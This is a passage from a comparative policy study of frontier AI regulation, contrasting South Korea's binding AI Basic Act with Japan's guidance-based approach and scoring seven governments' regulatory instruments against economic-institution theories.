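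Japan's main sanction is publicity, but its legal basis is less clear than many summaries suggest. According to Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan*, Article 16 allows the government to name a company that breaches its obligations. The article does not mention naming, only providing information and taking "other necessary measures". Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion*, an official summary, supports this wider reading because it lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice. The same summary says Japan aims to become the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

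Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, fits this approach. It has published guides on what to look for when evaluating AI systems and how to red team them, which help companies test their own products. It has also joined foreign institutes in testing models in several languages, which matters because a safeguard trained mainly on English may fail in Japanese. The institute cannot make a developer hand over a model or fix a fault, which is normal for such bodies. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies they studied could act on their own findings.

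Japan supports its own developers too, largely with computing power. The economy ministry's GENIAC programme has subsidised computing for many model developers since 2024. The public supercomputer ABCI 3.0 opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a stated peak of 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. Even if one developer had the whole machine, reaching the Korean threshold would take:

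10²⁶ ÷ (6.22 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, or 186 days

Real training runs achieve well under peak performance. At 40 per cent of peak, the run would last about fifteen months, so a machine that many researchers share is more useful for mid-sized models than for frontier ones.

| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on frontier developers | Assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents, report to the minister | Cooperate with government measures |
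| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations, with two further conditions | None |
| Official powers | Investigate, order a correction or suspension | Study harms, advise, ask for cooperation, probably name companies |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won, mostly deferred until at least January 2027 | None |
| Foreign companies | Larger ones without a Korean office need a local representative | No special duty |
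| Support for domestic models | A contest that narrows the field | Public computing and subsidies for many developers |

### Why the laws differ

Dependence on American companies cannot explain the difference, because both countries depend on them. CERRE expects countries in this position to prefer guidelines, which fits Japan, but Korea adopted a binding law despite its dependence. Its dependence may have helped to make that law mild. Since the American export order of June 2026, this dependence has given Seoul a reason to build its own models. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports Ha's warning that such controls could return at any time. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fear of losing access has sped up work on a Korean model for cybersecurity.

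The wish to protect domestic champions better explains Korea's high threshold and low fines than its decision to legislate. Korea concentrates its support on a few companies, so it has more to lose from strict rules. It might therefore have been expected to resist binding duties, as France did when it defended Mistral, but it adopted them.

Legislative politics explains that decision better. The Korean Act combined 19 bills from National Assembly members: 12 from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from both, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Many politicians therefore had a stake in passing something, and the ministry wrote the threshold and other details later. Japan's cabinet introduced its own bill, so ministers and officials controlled the first draft. But Japan's ruling coalition lacked a majority in the lower house when the bill passed, so a weak government is not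 enough to produce binding rules.

Korean legislators proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One, from Kim Seong-won of the conservative People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance. Others would loosen the Act, for example by exempting simple photo editing from labelling (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). In November the presidential council adopted a framework for all ministries to follow when they draft AI laws (박, 2026, *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*).

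Administrative tradition could explain Japan's approach. Japanese ministries have long steered companies with advice that has no legal force, and companies tend to follow it because they will need the same officials' goodwill again. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* links the Act to a newer idea, "agile governance", which holds that rigid rules set in advance soon go out of date in a fast-moving field. But Korean ministries once guided industry in much the same way, which leaves open why the tradition lasted better in Japan. Informal advice is also likely to work less well on a foreign developer that has few dealings with Japanese officials.

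Two countries are too few to separate these explanations firmly. The evidence best fits the explanation based on who drafted the legislation, which was individual legislators in Korea and the cabinet in Japan. Tradition is a plausible reason why the Japanese drafters chose guidance.

In practice, the two countries have so far differed less than their laws suggest. Korea spent 2026 advising companies, and a software industry association hosts the help desk for their questions about the Act, much as one would expect in a coordinated economy. The government also uses its own guidance, including ethics principles announced in August that experts criticised as lacking legal force, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*.

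### Did Korea go easier on its own companies?

The duties in Article 32 apply equally to Korean and foreign developers. The local-representative rule applies only to foreign developers, but it mainly gives officials a local contact like those they already have at LG and SK Telecom. For now, the threshold exempts the Korean teams, along with every foreign model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a range the EU regulates more heavily. Officials borrowed the threshold from American rules, so American companies had little reason to think it was aimed at them.

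Foreign companies could also argue for changes during the drafting. CCIA (2025), an American technology lobby, objected that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and asked for a clear distinction between those who build a system and those who put it into a service. The software lobby BSA sent comments in October and December 2025. The ministry then kept the decree largely unchanged, which disappointed both lobbies, and turned down the wider request to suspend the duties. Korean businesses were still asking for changes a year later, so they had not dictated the text either.

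The ministry favoured domestic companies more openly in its spending. It described the decree as a way to foster the Korean AI industry and promised to help pay for certification and impact assessments. ITIF complained that the Act favours small and medium-sized firms, which is a different bias from favouring LG or SK Telecom.

Enforcement is the stronger reason for concern. The ministry that selects and equips the national teams will also receive their safety reports and decide whether to investigate them. Bae Kyung-hoon, the minister since July 2025, ran LG AI Research before that. Neither fact shows that the ministry wrote the rules to benefit LG, which won its place in a contest whose judges included outside experts and users. But if LG builds the much larger models it plans, one could cross the 10²⁶ threshold after the grace period ends, and the ministry would then have to enforce the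 rules on a developer it has helped to fund.

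## How well economic institutions predict the instruments across countries

Schwab and colleagues offer a broader test than the single pair of South Korea and Japan. They mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that all have to deal with frontier models built elsewhere, so hosting a frontier developer cannot explain the differences in their rules.

### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

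The sample consists of the EU and nineteen other economies, including France, Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Kenya and Peru. According to outside estimates, no developer based in any of them had trained a model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by 30 July 2026. The researchers chose places in different regions whose languages they could mostly read, so the twenty are not representative of the rest of the world. They left out defence and national security, where governments often keep the rules secret.

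The data come from a search of official texts in June and July 2026 for four kinds of provision: duties to assess large-scale risks, tests and checks of models, prohibitions and ways to detect breaches of them, and reporting of serious incidents. The entry for each provision lists who has to act and whether the provision is in binding law. If a full search found nothing, the entry is an absence. An AI model proposed many of the entries, a researcher checked each one against the official text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction. The data cover 101 documents and contain 382 provisions and 205 absences.

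Governments mostly write about the same subjects. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, or fifteen without the EU law that applies in Germany. But only 85 provisions, or 22 per cent, are binding. The EU has 26 binding provisions and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Of the 136 provisions on testing and checking, only six are binding, and 90 provide for self-assessment by organisations.

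Schwab and colleagues describe the EU as the only jurisdiction that legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but in another passage they count Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act as such a requirement. South Korea is therefore a borderline case for any theory that predicts which countries mandate testing.

The figures give little support to the idea that coordinated economies legislate more. In 2001, Hall and Soskice classified Britain, Australia and Canada as liberal economies, and Germany, Japan and Switzerland as coordinated ones. All three liberal economies have some binding provisions, while the three coordinated ones have none of their own. This is the reverse of what the theory would suggest, but the comparison is crude. Germany has less need to legislate because the EU's AI Act applies there directly. Britain's twelve binding provisions are all in two laws on online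 safety and crime, and none imposes a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

A rule's legal form can also be a poor guide to its effect. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In June 2026 Japan updated its guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which calls for tests, a check before release and another after a major update. The guideline is not legally binding, but companies must meet its terms to sell to the Japanese government.

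### The most demanding bills

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would require developers to assess large-scale risks and evaluate their models. In Kenya and Nigeria, a regulator would accredit AI auditors, and Brazil's bill would require incident reports. None had passed by the end of July 2026, although Brazil's had been before its legislature for more than three years. Chile's government based its revised text closely on the EU's AI Act. According to an expert the researchers consulted, universities, companies and civil society groups opposed the text at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

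Schwab and colleagues note that places with more developed AI industries have mostly preferred voluntary approaches. They ask, but do not answer, whether regulatory ambition falls as a domestic industry grows. There are plausible reasons it might. A legislature with no developers at home can place most of the direct cost on foreign companies, and it hears less from local ones. A country with a few promising developers has something to protect, as France did in 2023. CERRE's point about the burden on small domestic developers matters less where there are hardly any.

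The evidence for such a pattern is thin. The researchers ranked the nineteen jurisdictions other than the EU on a combined score, and Brazil, Chile, Nigeria and Kenya came 12th, 14th, 17th and 19th. But the score includes defence, diplomacy and democracy, so it measures a country's overall influence more than the size of its AI industry. South Korea and South Africa are also exceptions to the pattern. South Korea came fourth and passed a binding law, while South Africa came 16th and has no provisions in any of the four areas after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April 2026.

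A simpler explanation is that bills tend to be stricter than laws. New York cut the maximum penalties in its frontier AI law by 90% before finalizing it, and British peers proposed a stricter approval scheme than the government would accept. This could explain why Kenya's bill is stricter than Japan's law, since the bill may still be weakened before it passes.

### Two ways of reading policy documents

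Other researchers have looked for national models in what governments write about AI, and reached opposite conclusions. In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review), Antoine and Chalmers analysed the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate), then grouped countries with similar scores.

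| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with climate and data | United States, Britain, Australia, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with ethics and regulation | Germany, France, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with economic and public-sector themes | China, Japan, India, Singapore, Estonia, Peru |
| Little emphasis on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

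EU members appear in all four groups, and China shares one with Japan and India, so the groups do not match the familiar division into American, European and Chinese models.

The groups do not match Hall and Soskice's types either. Four of the six liberal economies, including the United States, are in one group. Four of the seven coordinated economies that the article places, Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Sweden, are also in that group. The other three, Germany, Japan and Finland, are each in a different group.

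Kumar and colleagues found much clearer divisions in 24 policy documents published between 2018 and 2025. They coded how the documents allocate social risks and regulatory authority, how they deal with labour, and how far they turn ethical principles into institutions. They identified five models: rights-based in the EU, market-driven in the United States, state-centric in China, developmental in India, and a hybrid in Australia, Japan and Singapore. They argue that longstanding political and economic institutions produce these differences, even where governments use similar ethical language.

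The two studies disagree mainly because they asked different questions. Antoine and Chalmers measured what governments emphasise when they describe their plans, whereas Kumar and colleagues looked at who bears risks and who has authority, so both can be right about the same country. Denmark's strategy, for example, resembles the American one in its themes, yet developers who sell advanced models in Denmark must evaluate them under the AI Act.

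The studies' methods also made different answers likely. Treating the EU as a single region hides the differences between its members, which were among the main findings from the 56 strategies. Kumar and colleagues also chose their categories with a theory about institutions in mind. This is a sensible way to describe a country's approach, but it is weaker evidence that institutions caused it, because the categories already emphasize institutional differences. Their hybrid group also does not fit easily with the 2001 theory, since it puts Australia, a liberal economy, with Japan, a coordinated one.

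The number of governance models a study finds depends heavily on its method. *A Comparative Study of Artificial Intelligence Governance Patterns in Selected Countries* found three among seven countries. Brookings' *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* rated 34 countries high, medium or low on six attributes, which produced 31 different profiles. Only three pairs of countries matched, and the pairings were odd: France with Serbia, Sweden with the United Arab Emirates, and Belgium with Britain. The United States rated high on all six attributes and Canada low on all six, although both are liberal economies.

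### Scoring seven governments

A more direct test is to compare the instruments governments have used. In the table, the US federal government and the three states with frontier laws are separate cases. Official decisions about Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Manus count as the practice of the government that made them.

A case matches the theory if the government's main instrument for frontier developers is one predicted for its type of economy. Using industrial plans and subsidies does not make a case a mismatch, because China, the United States, South Korea and Japan all use them.

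| Government | Economic type | Home to a frontier developer | Predicted instrument | Written instrument | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Liberal | Yes | Disclosure, liability or testing by agreement | Testing by agreement: match | An export licence for Anthropic and a delayed launch for OpenAI, alongside agreed tests: miss |
| California, New York, Illinois | Liberal | Yes, in California | Disclosure, liability or testing by agreement | Disclosure, with audits in Illinois from 2028: match | Disclosure in California, and a lawsuit under older laws: match |
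| Britain | Liberal | Disputed, because of Google DeepMind | Disclosure, liability or testing by agreement | No frontier law; testing by agreement: match | Testing by agreement: match |
| EU | Mainly coordinated | No | Mandated testing | Mandated evaluation, with details in a code: match | Formal requests for information, but no fines yet: match |
| South Korea | Coordinated | No | Mandated testing | A duty to assess and reduce risks: narrow match | Advice, with fines mostly deferred: miss |
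| Japan | Coordinated | No | Mandated testing | Guidance and a duty to cooperate: miss | Guidance, reinforced by government purchasing: miss |
| China | State-led | Yes | Licensing and state-set goals | Filing before public release, and national plans: match | Filing, and subsidies that firms can decline: match |

The main rival explanation is whether a government hosts a frontier developer. CERRE expects governments without one to rely on guidelines and dialogue. A further inference is that governments with one will adopt binding rules because they can enforce them. On paper, these predictions are correct for the American states, China and Japan, and for Britain if Google DeepMind counts as foreign. They are wrong for the US federal government, whose order is voluntary, and for the EU and South Korea, which have binding laws.

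| How the cases are scored | Liberal | Coordinated | State-led | Total for economic type | Total for hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by written instrument | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| US federal by practice, the rest by written instrument | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| All by practice | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

Economic type predicts the instruments better than hosting a frontier developer does when governments are scored by their written rules. The two predict equally well if only the US federal government is scored by its practice, because the export licence was binding and the United States hosts the developer that received it. Hosting predicts better if every government is scored by its practice, since South Korea has so far mostly advised companies.

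Hosting predicts only whether rules are binding, though, which is easier because random guessing would be right about half the time. It cannot explain why California requires disclosure while China requires a filing before release. Counting Britain as a host would also give hosting one fewer match in every row of the table.

American and South Korean practice could both soon look different. The US federal government lifted the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI within three weeks, while its testing agreements continued. Someone who gave the agreements more weight could still conclude that federal practice fits the theory. South Korea's grace period could end in January 2027, and if officials then enforced the safety duties, its practice would fit the theory again.

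Some of the theory's matches are also weaker evidence than others. A government that picked at random from licensing, mandated testing, testing by agreement, disclosure, liability and state-set goals would match the liberal prediction half the time, because that prediction allows three of the six. The coordinated prediction allows only one, so it is harder to match. However, the theory arguably also allows voluntary codes where industry associations are strong. Counting those codes would make Japan a match, but then hardly any coordinated economy could fail the prediction.

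Nobody published these predictions before the governments acted. Anyone who derives them from a 2001 theory today already knows most of what the governments did, and can easily interpret the theory to fit.

### Few cases and disputed labels

With so few cases, one country can change a result. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, tested whether income, research capacity and ethical risk explain why some governments centralise AI governance and others spread it among local authorities and companies. They compared eight countries using fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each country a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a category. To test whether high income and strong research capacity together lead to decentralisation, the method compares each country's score for the condition, *x*, with its score for the outcome, *y*:

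consistency = sum of the smaller of *x* and *y* in each country ÷ sum of *x*

Consistency is 1 if no country's condition score is higher than its outcome score. The eight countries give 0.86. Without Singapore, which is rich and just strong enough in research but fairly centralised, the figure would be about 0.95. Sun and Chen also found that the result was not robust. When they raised the required consistency from 0.80 to 0.85, high income and strong research capacity were no longer enough without high ethical risk.

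Their scores show how much classifications can differ. China scored as the most decentralised of the eight, at 0.97, ahead of the United States at 0.88. The measure includes local AI policies, open models and developer communities, all of which China has in abundance. CERRE, by contrast, puts China under strong state control. Both classifications have a factual basis, since Chinese cities compete to attract AI companies while Beijing decides which chatbots may launch. But whether the evidence supported a theory about centralised states would depend on which measure a researcher chose.

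The labels for the seven governments are just as open to dispute. If South Korea's contest to build a national model makes its economy state-led, the theory should have predicted licensing, and it was wrong because South Korea imposed a safety duty instead. If Soskice was right in 2022 to put the United States in a category of its own, Britain is the only liberal economy left among the seven.

### Governments that copy one another

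A count also treats each government's choice as independent, but the three American states shared much of their text and South Korea borrowed the American compute threshold. Economies of different types can therefore have the same wording in their rules. Counting the three American states as one case solves only part of this problem.

Influence can also come from poorer countries or international bodies. *AI's shadow global governance*, an Arab News article by the leader of a team studying national AI strategies, argues that weaker countries learn from one another as well as from the great powers. It gives the example of India's digital identity and payments system, which many developing countries are imitating. According to the team's page at George Mason University, the World Bank's approach to AI has much in common with that of many developing countries. If the bank's advice shaped their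 strategies, similarities between those strategies would reveal little about the countries' own institutions. The bank's approach could also resemble theirs because it has listened to them.

But governments copy selectively. Schwab and colleagues found that jurisdictions outside South Korea had taken up the EU's category of high-risk uses, but that none had adopted its category of general-purpose models by name. Copying alone cannot explain this difference. Domestic institutions might explain it, and so might the fact that a government can supervise a local hospital or bank more easily than a developer in California.

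### Strategies are not rules

A national strategy does not reliably show what a developer has to do. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a strategy can allocate money without giving anyone an enforceable right, and that voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a law but carry no penalty. They therefore compare each government's full set of laws, institutions, funding and guidance, because looking only at one famous document can miss both strengths and gaps.

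The choice of document matters most for the United States. Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put the country in the growth-oriented group. They say the White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group. Anthropic could not have learned from either document that it would need an export licence in June.
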